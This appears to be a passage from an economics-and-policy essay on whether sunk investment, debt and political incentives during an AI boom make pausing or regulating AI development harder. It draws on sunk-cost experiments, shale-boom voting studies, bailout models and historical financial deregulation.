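In these models, firms gain power by withholding money. The claim about AI abundance instead concerns money that firms do spend, on capacity that a restriction would leave idle. Growth in that capacity protects the industry only if the cost of closing it rises faster than the harm it does, perhaps because hospitals and banks have come to depend on it, or if the people who would pay for the closure have more influence than those at risk. Suppose a small AI industry does expected harm of 10 a year and closing it would cost 8. A government that weighs the two should close it. If the industry grows tenfold and both figures grow with it, closing it costs 80 and prevents harm of 100, so the government should still close it.

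Expected regulation can also speed up the activity it targets. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox. If owners of oil fields expect carbon taxes to rise steeply, they have a reason to pump more oil now. An AI developer that expects a cap on training in two years might likewise bring its largest training run forward.

The comparison works less well for new data centres, because investors can decide not to build them, whereas the oil already exists. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and earns 30 a year, and investors expect a ban in three years that would close it. It would earn only 90 before the ban, so nobody would build it. If the ban exempts existing facilities, investors hurry to finish before the deadline. A government that announces a limit early and exempts existing capacity may therefore cause the rush to build that it wanted to prevent.

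### Rescue when many firms are exposed

A developer may take on bills it could not pay during a pause because it expects the state to help. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole (2012) explain why this expectation depends on what other firms do. They study banks that rely on short-term loans. A central bank can help these banks by cutting interest rates, but the cut affects the entire economy, and part of the harm it does is the same however many banks need help.

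Suppose a rescue has a fixed cost of 30, however many banks it saves, and each failing bank would cost the public 10. The authorities would let one or two banks fail but would rescue five. A bank can therefore count on help only if enough others have taken the same risks, which gives each bank a reason to copy the others. Farhi and Tirole conclude that breaking up large banks would not help, because the problem is their shared exposure. They recommend limits on short-term debt.

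The argument about banks applies to AI developers only if their failure would also spread to lenders, suppliers or share prices. The American dispute over a federal backstop for AI shows that people already take the possibility of a rescue seriously. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, but adds that a major AI disaster might bring a regulatory backlash instead of a bailout.

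A promise to bail out banks can also make them more careful. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (2014) points out that a bank has little reason to be careful if other banks' failures will probably cause it to fail anyway. A government that supports failing banks reduces that danger.

An expected rescue encourages AI developers to sign larger commitments before they borrow. Once a developer has borrowed, however, it has less reason to resist if the government orders a pause and covers the shortfall of 15. But taxpayers then bear the cost, and a finance ministry facing the same bill from several developers may itself resist the pause.

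### Debts that governments leave to their successors

Governments can use debt to limit what later governments do. *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows that a government with more expensive plans will replace it. If it leaves debt, its successor has to use tax revenue to service it, and public spending ends up between the levels the two governments would each have chosen. If the conservative government is the more stubborn of the two, in the model's sense of the term, it borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power.

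*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* reaches a similar result for parties that disagree about what to spend money on. The more they disagree, the more debt they build up.

In Persson and Svensson's model, debt restricts a successor's spending in general. To commit a successor to continuing AI development in particular, a government would have to leave debts that are easy to pay only if AI growth continues. Suppose a state collects taxes of 100 if AI keeps advancing and 90 under a pause, and has to spend 80 on pensions and services. With interest payments of 5, it can afford the pause. If an earlier government borrowed against the expected AI revenue and left interest payments of 15, a pause would leave the budget 5 short.

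The successor government is in the same position whether the earlier one intended this or simply believed the forecasts. But a state can usually raise taxes or borrow again, so a shortfall of this size is much less dangerous to it than to a developer.

### Reasons to wait before investing

Investors who know that an investment is hard to reverse have a reason to wait. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory of this choice. Suppose a data centre costs 100, and in a year investors will learn whether it is worth 150 or 70, with equal probability. If they build now, they gain 10 on average. If they wait and build only after good news, they gain 25 on average, so waiting is better unless a year's delay costs them more than 15.

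A possible pause on AI development adds to investors' uncertainty, so those who take it seriously should build less. Competition weakens this caution, because a rival that builds now may take the customers.

By the same theory, once a data centre is built, keeping it open at a loss can make sense for a year or two if demand might return and reopening would be expensive. It was a mistake for the chip hall's owners when they had no prospect of recovery. Uncertainty can therefore delay both investment and closure.

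Developers can restart training after a pause, and growing compute helps them catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose compute doubles every six months. If it starts a year late, it needs one eighth of its compute, instead of one half, to follow its original research path, and can use the rest for safety research or to serve customers.

Delay is worthwhile only if safety research is productive enough. Gan takes the numbers for his scenario from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With development at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. One policy that puts all spare compute into safety research cuts this to 8%, even if that research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet its limits on risk and delay. Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including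 all of the value from the first two. A developer with large bills could not survive two years without customers, and Gan's model leaves out who pays for the growing compute.

### When capital cannot leave

Before a company builds, it can seek favourable terms by playing governments against each other. Once it has built something it cannot move, the host government can change those terms. Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies, called this the obsolescing bargain.

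The owners of the $100 million chip hall expected to keep $4 million a year after running costs and loan payments, so an extra tax above that would have stopped them from building it. Once the hall exists, it can stay open as long as it covers its $8 million running costs, so the state could take up to $22 million of the $30 million that customers pay. Lock-in therefore makes the owners easier to tax or regulate, even as it makes a closure more painful for them.

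A government has this power only if it doesn't need the company's goodwill. The company can't move its buildings or electricity connections, but its researchers can leave and it can transfer the files that contain a trained model. A government that hopes to attract more data centres also has a reason to keep its promises about existing ones. Companies that fear sudden rule changes may demand higher returns, make shorter commitments or decide not to invest.

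### Conditions that decide between the models

Investors who expect a pause before they sign contracts can plan for it, but if the pause surprises them, they are already committed to the payments. Whether the government or the industry then has more bargaining power depends on which would lose more from a halt, and on whether the industry's losses would spread to the public.

Whether a developer defaults also depends on the type of pause. The developer with bills of 80 defaults if it pauses alone, because its revenue falls to 55. If a law makes every developer pause, the developer's customers have no better model to switch to, so its revenue might fall only to 75 and it would finish the year with 5. A contract that cancelled a quarter of its bills during a government-ordered pause would also leave it with 5, even if its revenue fell to 55.

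But a developer that can afford to pause may still prefer to train. Its owners keep 5 under the shared pause, while training would leave them with 27 on average, even with the 10% chance of disaster. Cancelling bills or sharing the pause makes pausing affordable, but the owners will still choose to train unless they bear more of the harm or a regulator stops them.

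## Experiments on sunk costs and on people given shares

The indebted companies in the previous section respond only to payments they still owe. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people also persist with a project because of money they have already spent on it. If this is true of the people who run AI companies and ministries, past investment makes it harder for them to slow or pause AI development even when they have no debts. Experimenters can test for this effect by randomly assigning who has spent more. Economists have also randomly assigned shares to people to see whether having something to lose in the future changes their politics.

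### Theatre tickets and an outclassed aircraft

In the best-known field experiment, Arkes and Blumer (*The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, 1985) had the seller at a university ticket window charge the first 60 buyers of a season ticket $15, $13 or $8, in a random order. They dropped six people who were buying as couples, then counted ticket stubs after each play.

Once people had paid, they all held the same tickets, so the price should not have affected attendance. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, in the same order.

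The evidence for this famous result is thin. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and price had no significant effect in the test covering the whole season. The effect appears only in the first half of the season, and only with one-tailed tests, which check only for a difference in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, neither difference would reach the usual 5% threshold. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount.

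The aircraft question produced a much larger effect. Some students imagined running a company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling one that is faster and far more economical. Other students imagined that the company had spent nothing yet, and that an employee suggested using its last $1 million to develop such a plane. Arkes and Blumer also asked both questions about someone else's company.

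| Situation | Students who would spend the money |
|---|---|
| Own company, project 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Own company, nothing spent yet | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Another company, project 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Another company, nothing spent yet | 2 of 37 (5%) |

This comparison is flawed because $1 million buys the rest of a $10 million plane when the project is nearly complete, but only a $1 million plane, which may be worse, when nothing has been spent. Arkes and Blumer tried to rule this out by asking another group about a new $10 million plane, and again only 10 of 60 agreed. But that group would have had to spend the full $10 million, so nobody without a sunk cost was offered a $10 million plane for $1 million. Similarly, a half-built data centre costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, so wanting to finish it need not be a bias.

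Arkes and Blumer explain the effect with prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its dollar amount. A fan with a free ticket to a game must travel through a snowstorm, which is as bad as losing $9 and so causes 3 units of pain. The game would give him 3 units of pleasure, so he doesn't mind whether he goes. His friend paid $16 for her ticket. If she stays at home, the wasted $16 causes 4 units of pain. If she goes, the ticket and the storm together are a $25 loss, which causes 5 units of pain, but the game gives her 3 units of pleasure. Going leaves her at −2 instead of −4, so she goes.

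They also think that people hate to appear wasteful. When students imagined having to throw away one of two identical frozen dinners, 21 said they would eat the one that had cost $5, 2 chose the one that had cost $3, and 66 had no preference. If this is the motive, people should resist shelving a finished model more than pausing training, which doesn't look very wasteful because the chips stay in use.

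Past spending may also affect what people expect. Students who had already invested in the plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success, compared with 34% among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or whether deciding to continue made them optimistic. If investors in AI react the same way, their spending will strengthen the expectation of abundance that prompted it.

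Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who counted on this reaction. He wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, because once the concrete was in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us". He was too confident. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island was finished but never entered commercial service.

### People responsible for an earlier failure

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, an experiment with 240 business students. Each student played a manager allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division received the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. They then heard that the division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other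 groups gave the previously funded division an average of about $9 million.

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had uneven results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose methods were registered in advance, found partial support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a similar experiment by the standards of experimental economics. Their subjects reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the first investment themselves. Responsibility probably matters, but less reliably than Staw's result suggests.

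### Using what is paid for and paying for more

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 results from research published between 1976 and 2013. The average effect was 0.496 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, this means the average person with a high sunk cost is more inclined to continue than about 69% of people with a low one or none.

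The individual results differ far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. Journals may also have turned down studies that found no effect. Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take 148 missing results to reduce the average to 0.2, a small effect. This assumes the missing results show no effect on average. If they showed the opposite effect on average, fewer would be enough.

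Roth and colleagues separate decisions about using something already paid for from decisions about spending more to finish a project. The average sunk-cost effect is 0.581 for use and 0.443 for further spending, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on use seems to weaken with time since payment, as it did for the theatregoers, whereas the effect on further spending was larger in studies with the longest delays, although that estimate is very imprecise.

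AI developers make both kinds of decision. They decide whether to use the chips they already have, and whether to spend more money to train the next model or finish a data centre. If the pattern holds, their attachment to chips they have bought should fade within a year or so, while their attachment to an unfinished programme may last. Stopping construction or training would then be harder than limiting the use of existing systems.

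Knowing that sunk costs should be ignored doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and would enjoy the cheaper one more. About a third chose the more expensive trip, whether or not they had studied economics. Roth and colleagues found no significant benefit from familiarity with economic decisions across all the studies they reviewed. Some individual studies did find one, including a 1990 study in which people who knew the decision context showed no sunk-cost effect. The boards of AI companies may therefore be less prone to the effect than students asked to imagine running an airline, because they know their business much better.

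People also persist with failing projects for reasons other than sunk costs. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues examined features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressures and the structure of the organisation. An AI company that continues after a disappointing model may be responding to any of these.

### Experiments with real money

Most of the students in these experiments spent imaginary money. Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices and found no sign that people who paid more used it more. Friedman and colleagues ran a computer treasure hunt that charged players to sail to an island and to dig there. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

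In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) had participants make an initial investment and then decide whether to put in more money to continue the project. The larger the first investment, the less likely participants were to continue, which is the reverse of the usual sunk-cost effect. The usual effect appeared when they were given imaginary scenarios instead. An earlier version, *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020), also varied who was responsible for the first investment, and this made no difference.

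Negrini and colleagues suggest that risk aversion or loss aversion could explain the result. Someone who has just lost much of their money in the experiment may be less willing to gamble the rest. However, Arkes and Blumer used attitudes to loss to explain why people continue, so psychological theory alone can't predict which way an AI investor would react to a bad year.

For decisions about further spending, Roth and colleagues found larger sunk-cost effects in field studies and surveys than in imagined scenarios, which suggests that the effect can persist outside the laboratory.

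### Acquisitions that became more expensive by chance

Guenzel's *In Too Deep* (2025) uses something close to a random experiment on chief executives. Some companies buy others with a fixed number of their own shares, so the price in dollars changes if the stock market moves between signing and completion. A buyer who promises a million shares worth $100 each pays $108.5 million if a market rise lifts the share price by 8.5%. The buyer is already bound by the agreement, and the movement of the whole market gives no information about whether the purchase was wise.

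Guenzel's 2020 draft covers 558 acquisitions with a median price of $99 million. The upper and lower quartiles of the market movement were 8.5 percentage points apart, and companies at the upper quartile were 8% to 9% less likely to sell the acquired business in a given period than those at the lower quartile.

A rising market might affect later sales of acquired businesses for other reasons, such as an increase in their value. Guenzel therefore looked at market movements after completion, and at market movements in deals that fixed the price in dollars, where the market could not change the cost. Neither predicted later sales. He also estimates that companies' shares returned 3.8% less than expected during the extra time they kept the acquired businesses.

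The effect fell by 30% to 50% after the chief executive who had made the purchase left, so replacing a manager seems to remove only part of the attachment. Companies still run by their founders, such as Anthropic under Amodei, have not had this partial correction.

### Whether continuing is a mistake

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people often have good reason to take past spending into account. Past spending may be informative, affect their reputation, or leave them without the money or time to try something else.

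An invented example illustrates the point about information. Suppose a prize worth $10 is in one of ten rooms, and searching each room costs $3. Finding the prize would take 5.5 searches on average and cost $16.50, so nobody should start. But someone who has already searched five rooms without finding it needs only three more searches on average, at a cost of $9. That person should continue because they know which five rooms are empty, even though the money spent searching them is gone.

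Past failures can also be a reason to stop, if they make it less likely that an approach works at all. An AI developer may reasonably treat its earlier training runs as evidence about the next one, but it should then give the same weight to any evidence of danger from those runs. This defence of continuing therefore doesn't favour scaling in particular.

It is often hard to tell a bias from slow learning. Two studies from the 1990s found that professional basketball teams stuck with players they had picked early in the draft, which is consistent with a sunk-cost effect. But as Guenzel notes, the teams may simply have thought highly of those players and changed their minds gradually.

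Umphres (2020) provides direct evidence that people gain a better reputation by continuing. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, participants rated decision-makers who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. This pattern persisted with real money at stake, but reversed when there was no earlier investment. A chief executive or minister who continues a failing project may therefore be acting sensibly for their own career, while the company or the public bears the loss.

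Guenzel rejects the version of this explanation found in standard economic models, in which managers avoid abandoning a project because failure would reveal that they lack skill. Observers can't judge a manager's skill from a chance movement in the stock market. Umphres's results leave open the possibility that observers may simply admire people who don't let money go to waste. A chief executive would then have more reason to hold on after a costlier purchase, even if the extra cost was bad luck.

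Philosophers and psychologists have also defended honouring sunk costs. Doody argues that social creatures can reasonably want their past actions to form a plausible story that doesn't expose their misfortunes, and that this sometimes means honouring sunk costs. According to IESE, a business school, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie argue that people often cannot fully rank their options, so sticking with an earlier choice keeps them consistent. That is reasonable when neither option is clearly better, but the students who chose to finish the plane knew that the rival's was superior.

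The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing cases of the sunk cost fallacy mostly involve organisations and probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition. The race between AI developers is one such cause.

Whether persisting with a project is irrational may not affect the strength of restraint, since projects continue either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because a blunt adviser might correct a chief executive's bias but not remove a well-founded fear of looking weak.

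### Voters who received shares

The economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo ran an experiment before Israel's 2015 election and reported it in *Valuing Peace* in 2019. They gave Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to people chosen at random from a sample of more than a thousand likely voters, along with incentives to trade for up to seven weeks. They sent the recipients no political messages. Those who received assets became more likely than the others to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

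Jha and Shayo found that trading had made these voters less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of what conflict could do to the whole economy, and that the voters were not simply protecting their own small portfolios. Israeli and Palestinian assets ended up having similar effects.

For *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Yotam Margalit and Shayo gave people across England money to invest for six weeks. Those who invested in shares moved to the right on personal responsibility, equality and whether people deserve what they earn, and also on policy. Margalit and Shayo think this happened because the participants became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less.

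The English results suggest that investors might oppose regulation of business, including AI companies. The Israeli investors became more concerned about a danger to the entire economy, which suggests that shareholders who see advanced AI as that kind of danger might support a pause. Shareholders who think a pause would cause a crash might oppose it for the same reason.

What people own could also affect their incentive to support a pause. Suppose one saver has $100,000 in a broad fund with 30% in AI companies, and another has $100,000 entirely in AI shares. A pause that cuts AI share prices by 20% costs the first saver $6,000 and the second $20,000. An AI disaster that halved all share prices would cost each of them $50,000. If the pause makes that disaster 15 percentage points less likely, it saves each of them an expected $7,500. Overall, the first saver gains $1,500 from the pause, while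 the second loses $12,500.

The participants in both experiments received their stakes as gifts, so the results provide little evidence about investors who spent years of savings or borrowed money to buy theirs. A closer test would be to randomly give people AI shares, a broad fund or cash, then ask them whether they support a pause on AI training.

### Boards, ministries and pension savers

Guenzel's study is the best guide to how boards might behave, because it concerns experienced executives and large sums. But chief executives often decide the purchases it covers largely on their own. A decision to pause AI training may also involve directors, lenders and cloud suppliers, some of whom have no earlier decision to defend, though they may have money at stake.

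A company's past mistakes may also matter. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that persisting too long with a bad project affects later decisions differently than abandoning a good one too early. An AI company that held back a product and watched a rival succeed with a similar one may have learned a different lesson than one that released something harmful.

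Elections bring in new decision-makers, and Staw's result suggests that they should be less attached to failing projects. But new ministers still face voters who may admire persistence, as Umphres's subjects did. In 1981, when the US Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton argued that stopping a project that had already received $1.1 billion would mishandle taxpayers' money. Arkes and Blumer accept that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but Denton evidently expected the argument to persuade people.

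The sunk-cost experiments are least relevant to pension savers, who can usually move their money out of AI shares at the market price. Savers gain or lose depending on what those shares are worth later, so the share experiments are a better comparison. But Jha and Shayo's participants had reasons to follow the market and trade, while many pension savers never look at what their fund owns. Savers' political views may therefore change less, even though they have far more of their wealth at stake and for much longer.

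## Statistical studies of votes and regulation during booms

Researchers cannot create an investment boom in a town to see how it votes over the next ten years, so they compare places, legislators or periods that had more of a boom with others that had less. The comparison is most convincing when something unrelated to politics determined which ones had the boom, as in American shale drilling, where the main factor was geology.

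### Shale gas and the voters it enriched

Shale is a dense rock that can hold oil and gas. Geologists knew where the American deposits were decades before companies could profit from them. Around 2003, Devon Energy made drilling them profitable by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which cracks the rock with water and chemicals. Drillers paid landowners an upfront bonus and a share of later revenue. In the Haynesville Shale of Louisiana and Texas, bonuses rose within a year from a few hundred dollars an acre to as much as $30,000. At that price, the owner of a square mile received $19.2 million before the wells produced anything.

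In *Voter Preferences and Political Change*, Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan (2016) studied elections from 1996 to 2012 in the seven states with nearly all the shale production. Republicans generally supported fracking, while Democrats worried more about the environment. The economists tested whether the Republican vote grew more where companies drilled more wells, controlling for each place's usual political leaning and for national swings.

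In elections to the House of Representatives, an average boom raised the Republican share of the vote by 3.2 percentage points. The gain was 4.5 points where a Democrat held the seat and close to zero where a Republican did. Democrats in boom districts became 23 points more likely to lose their seats. Fedaseyeu and colleagues link the boom to 17 seats, nearly half of the Republican majority in 2015.

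The economists also looked at how members of Congress voted. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, scores members from 0 to 100 by how often they take the liberal side. In boom districts, the representative's score fell by about 14 points on average. But when the economists compared each member with their own earlier record, the fall was only about 2 points, which could be chance. Most of the fall therefore came from voters replacing their representatives rather than from members changing how they voted. The Democrats who moved furthest to the right were no more likely to keep their seats. The new members also voted differently on subjects unrelated to energy, such as civil rights.

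An AI boom could weaken legislative support for restraint in the same way, even if no sitting legislator changed their mind. Voters would have to gain visibly from AI, and the parties would have to disagree about restraining it.

The main threat to this result is that places already turning Republican might have permitted more wells. Fedaseyeu and colleagues find no such trend before the boom. They also point out that states control drilling, and that state courts or legislatures overturned local bans in towns such as Denton, Texas. Their estimates are similar but less precise when they replace the number of wells drilled with a prediction based on how much shale lies under each place.

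Shale counties were also more rural, and rural voters may have moved towards Republicans for other reasons. Among places that all had shale booms, those with more wells still moved further towards Republicans in House, Senate and presidential elections, but not clearly in elections for governor. This makes the rural explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the most heavily drilled places may also have been the most rural.

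### Neighbours on either side of the Marcellus Shale

In *The Broad Impact of a Narrow Conflict*, Cooper, Kim and Urpelainen (2018) use only the presence of shale underground, because they think that counting wells cannot establish a cause when regulation affects drilling. Their sample is 55 congressional districts along the edge of the Marcellus Shale, a formation in the north-eastern United States. Hardly anyone expected a gas boom there in 2004. Companies drilled six shale wells in Pennsylvania in 2005 and 1,221 in 2010.

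The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, records which side of each important vote in Congress favours the environment. The table gives the estimated chance that a representative took that side.

| Districts | 2003–04 | 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|
| With shale | 43% | 33% |
| Neighbours without shale | 38% | 43% |

Support fell by 10 points in the shale districts and rose by 5 in the others, so the estimated effect of shale is a drop of 15 points. Allowing each state its own trend raises the estimated drop to 20 points. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few districts, and the usual margin of error around the 15 points runs from about 2 to 28.

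Cooper and colleagues also find that the change came more from electing new representatives than from existing ones changing their positions. Shale districts became at least 26 points more likely to have a Republican representative, relative to neighbouring districts. Where the same party held the seat throughout, support for the environment fell by at most 8 points. Support fell by 18 points on energy and drilling votes and by 7 points on votes unrelated to shale, though this difference could be due to chance. They suggest that in a less polarised country, voters might elect someone who favours drilling without also getting weaker protection for oceans and wildlife.

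The last election in the data was in 2010, when Republicans won a landslide. A swing that affected shale districts and other districts equally would cancel out in the comparison, but the shale districts had started with somewhat fewer Republican representatives, so they may have had more vulnerable Democrats to lose. The data also end before slow environmental damage could turn voters against drilling. The sample includes New York, which had a moratorium on fracking, but the estimates are at least as large without it.

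### Voters who stayed home and donors who gave more

A party's vote share can rise because people switch to it or because its opponents stop voting. *Voters and Donors* (Sances and You, 2022) matched records of individual voters and donors to the wells in their postcodes. According to The Journal of Politics Blog's *How Fracking Increased Inequality in Political Participation*, turnout in presidential elections fell by one or two points in fracking areas, and by as much as ten among the most liberal voters. In the seven main shale states, donations to Republicans rose by about 20% and donations to Democrats fell by a similar proportion.

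The two political scientists suspect that the boom drew young people out of education and made elections less competitive, both of which reduce turnout. Fedaseyeu and colleagues found more candidates running in districts with a Democratic incumbent, which seems to contradict the second explanation. Both could be right if a boom leads to one competitive election and then a safe Republican seat.

Lower turnout can explain only part of the shift. In exit polls, which survey only people who voted, the share of Democrats voting for a Republican was nearly twice as high in shale districts as elsewhere. Suppose 10 of every 100 Democrats normally vote Republican. For lower turnout alone to double that share, 50 of the other 90 would have to stay home. But the polls cover only the years after drilling began, so they can't rule out that Democrats in these districts were already more likely to vote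 Republican beforehand.

Voters sometimes punish officials for the harm a boom causes. Boomhower (2021), in *When Do Environmental Externalities Have Electoral Consequences?*, found that earthquakes caused by oil and gas production measurably affected elections for an energy regulator, but not elections for another office that also influences energy policy. In most elections, voters have only one vote to express their views on taxes, schools and every other issue, so AI harms may count for little even if many people care about them.

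People who lose from a boom may also blame the wrong cause. Cheap shale gas took customers from coal. According to research described in Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Fracking and the Rightward Shift of Working Class Voters*, many Democrats in coal country blamed environmental rules for the loss and began voting Republican. Similarly, workers who lose their jobs during an AI boom won't necessarily demand limits on AI.

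The political effect of a boom also depends on who receives the money. American landowners own the gas beneath their land and could see what a drilling ban would cost them. Fedaseyeu and colleagues cite research showing that in Brazil, where the government controls the oil, booms paid for patronage and helped incumbents. A data centre doesn't closely resemble either case, because it may pay a lot of local tax but most of its profits go to shareholders who live elsewhere.

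### Finns who became shareholders

The experiments in which people received shares lasted only weeks and involved small sums. In Finland, about 120,000 people who had never owned listed shares received them through their telephone companies. To get a telephone line, Finns had to buy a certificate in a local mutual, a company owned by its customers. In 1998 and 1999, three of the 17 mutuals listed on the stock exchange, and each certificate became between €262 and €3,088 worth of shares in the same business.

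*Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) compared election results in about 2,300 postcodes before and after the conversions. The published version reports an increase of 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points in the right-of-centre vote where the mutuals had converted.

Changes in wealth explain little of this, according to the 2013 version. Most recipients kept their shares for years and would have gained very little from lower taxes on them. Kaustia and colleagues think that owning a listed company made people pay more attention to the economy and see it as investors do. Turnout rose only slightly, if at all, so at least some people probably changed parties.

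The converted areas were richer and more urban than the rest of Finland, so the economists compared them with places that had similar incomes, education and voting trends. The effect remained. A harder problem is that only three companies converted. Anything else that happened in those three regions around the same time could be mistaken for an effect of owning shares, even with data from many postcodes.

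The result suggests that pension savers might move to the political right merely by learning that they own AI shares. It is weaker evidence of how they would view limits on AI, because the Finns voted for parties with views on many subjects, and their telephone companies posed no danger to them.

### Lenders and borrowers before the 2008 crisis

In the years before 2008, American lenders greatly expanded subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. The economists Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi studied how this affected Congress in *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (2013). They compared House members by how much money they received from the mortgage industry and how many of their constituents were subprime borrowers.

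From 2002, the mortgage industry gave a growing share of its donations to members of Congress whose districts had many subprime borrowers. Donations and the share of subprime borrowers in a district both became better predictors of how members voted on housing bills. Lenders and borrowers both had an interest in continued lending, at least while house prices rose. A coalition of AI companies, their customers and the towns that tax them would have a similar structure.

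Donations may follow a legislator's opinions as well as shape them, since lenders have good reason to support members who already agree with them. A member with many subprime borrowers among their constituents may also have supported easier credit because poorer constituents wanted homes. In *Regulatory Cycles*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Dagher (2018) accepts that private interests influenced such votes but does not rule out that legislators were also concerned for the public.

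*A Fistful of Dollars*, by Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, studies mortgage lenders. Between 2000 and 2007, those that lobbied hardest on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes and expanded their lending faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had grown most. These lenders' shares did unusually badly during the crisis and unusually well when the government announced its bailout.

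Lobbying may have kept rules loose and so allowed reckless lending, or the risky lending may have come first and led to the lobbying, since risky lenders have the most to lose from strict rules. The study is good evidence that the most exposed companies lobby most, but it can't establish how different the rules would have been without that lobbying.

### Rules that loosen as prices rise

Dagher used histories of ten famous booms and crashes, from England's South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's housing boom of the 2000s, to see what governments did to financial rules in each. In nine of them, governments loosened rules or supervision, and often subsidised borrowing. England's Bubble Act of 1720 banned new joint-stock companies that lacked Parliament's approval. It lasted about a century, until Parliament repealed it in 1825, under heavy lobbying at the height of the next bubble. In both 1720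 and 1825, members of Parliament had invested heavily in the companies they protected, and many did so again during the railway boom.

Governments can also loosen rules by failing to enforce them. The budget of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices share markets, rose steadily from 1985 to 1995. It then stayed flat, adjusted for inflation, while share prices soared, and grew quickly only after the crash. Budgets are an imperfect measure of enforcement, however. Ireland kept increasing spending on its financial regulators throughout its boom while announcing that they would regulate with a light touch.

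The legal scholar Erik Gerding similarly argues in *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation* that bubbles weaken financial law because governments repeal rules and enforce the remaining ones less strictly, while more firms avoid or break them.

This happened in Spain despite clear warnings. Regional governments controlled both building permits and local savings banks, many of them run by former politicians. The European Commission warned of a housing bubble in 2003, and the Spanish central bank was worried too. The government did nothing before the 2004 election. When advisers then urged the new prime minister to reduce tax breaks for home buyers, he refused for political reasons.

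Sweden is the exception among the ten. It removed old restrictions on banks before its crisis in the early 1990s, but supervision did not weaken during the boom. Dagher attributes this to strong institutions and low corruption.

His method looks only at failures, because he chose his cases from a well-known list of great financial bubbles. The list would omit any booms that faded quietly and in which governments resisted deregulation. In almost all ten cases, deregulation also came before the boom as well as during it, so loose rules may have caused the investment.

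Dagher offers a simple explanation for why rules loosen during booms. If voters and politicians become as optimistic as investors, they think a crash is unlikely and see less need for costly rules. Even an honest government with no investments to protect would then loosen them. So even a perfect match between booms and loose rules would not show that money already invested protects an industry. For AI, Dagher's explanation would support Amodei's version of the claim, in which the prize alone is enough to weaken regulation.

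*Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) adds elections to this explanation. In its model, some politicians are incompetent and voters are polarised. Competent politicians take risks with regulation to show their ability, and the rules end up too loose in good times.

### What governments do after a crash

Dagher finds that the governing party or leading politicians lost power after nine of the ten crashes. In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party lost office in 1993 after governing since 1955. New governments usually promised stricter regulation and often created new agencies to carry it out. Spain moved its savings banks' business into new commercial banks under the central bank's supervision, and barred elected officials from the savings banks' governing bodies. Using surveys of banking rules in many countries between 2001 and 2011, Dagher also finds that regulation tightened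 more where a crisis had cost the government more.

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi are less hopeful. In *Resolving Debt Overhang*, a 2014 study of many countries, they found that after financial crises voters became more polarised and legislatures more fragmented, and that the resulting stalemates made major economic reform less likely. They were thinking especially of relief for indebted households, which American creditors largely avoided while securing bailouts for themselves.

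These findings can be reconciled. Rules for banks impose costs on an unpopular industry, whereas debt relief transfers money between large groups of voters and so needs a broader coalition. Timing also matters, because a government may have only a few years after a crash in which it can pass strict rules. The United States adopted the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after 2008, in July 2010, when Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. They lost the House that November. Spain reformed its savings banks before the elections of 2015 and 2016, which left no party able to form a stable coalition.

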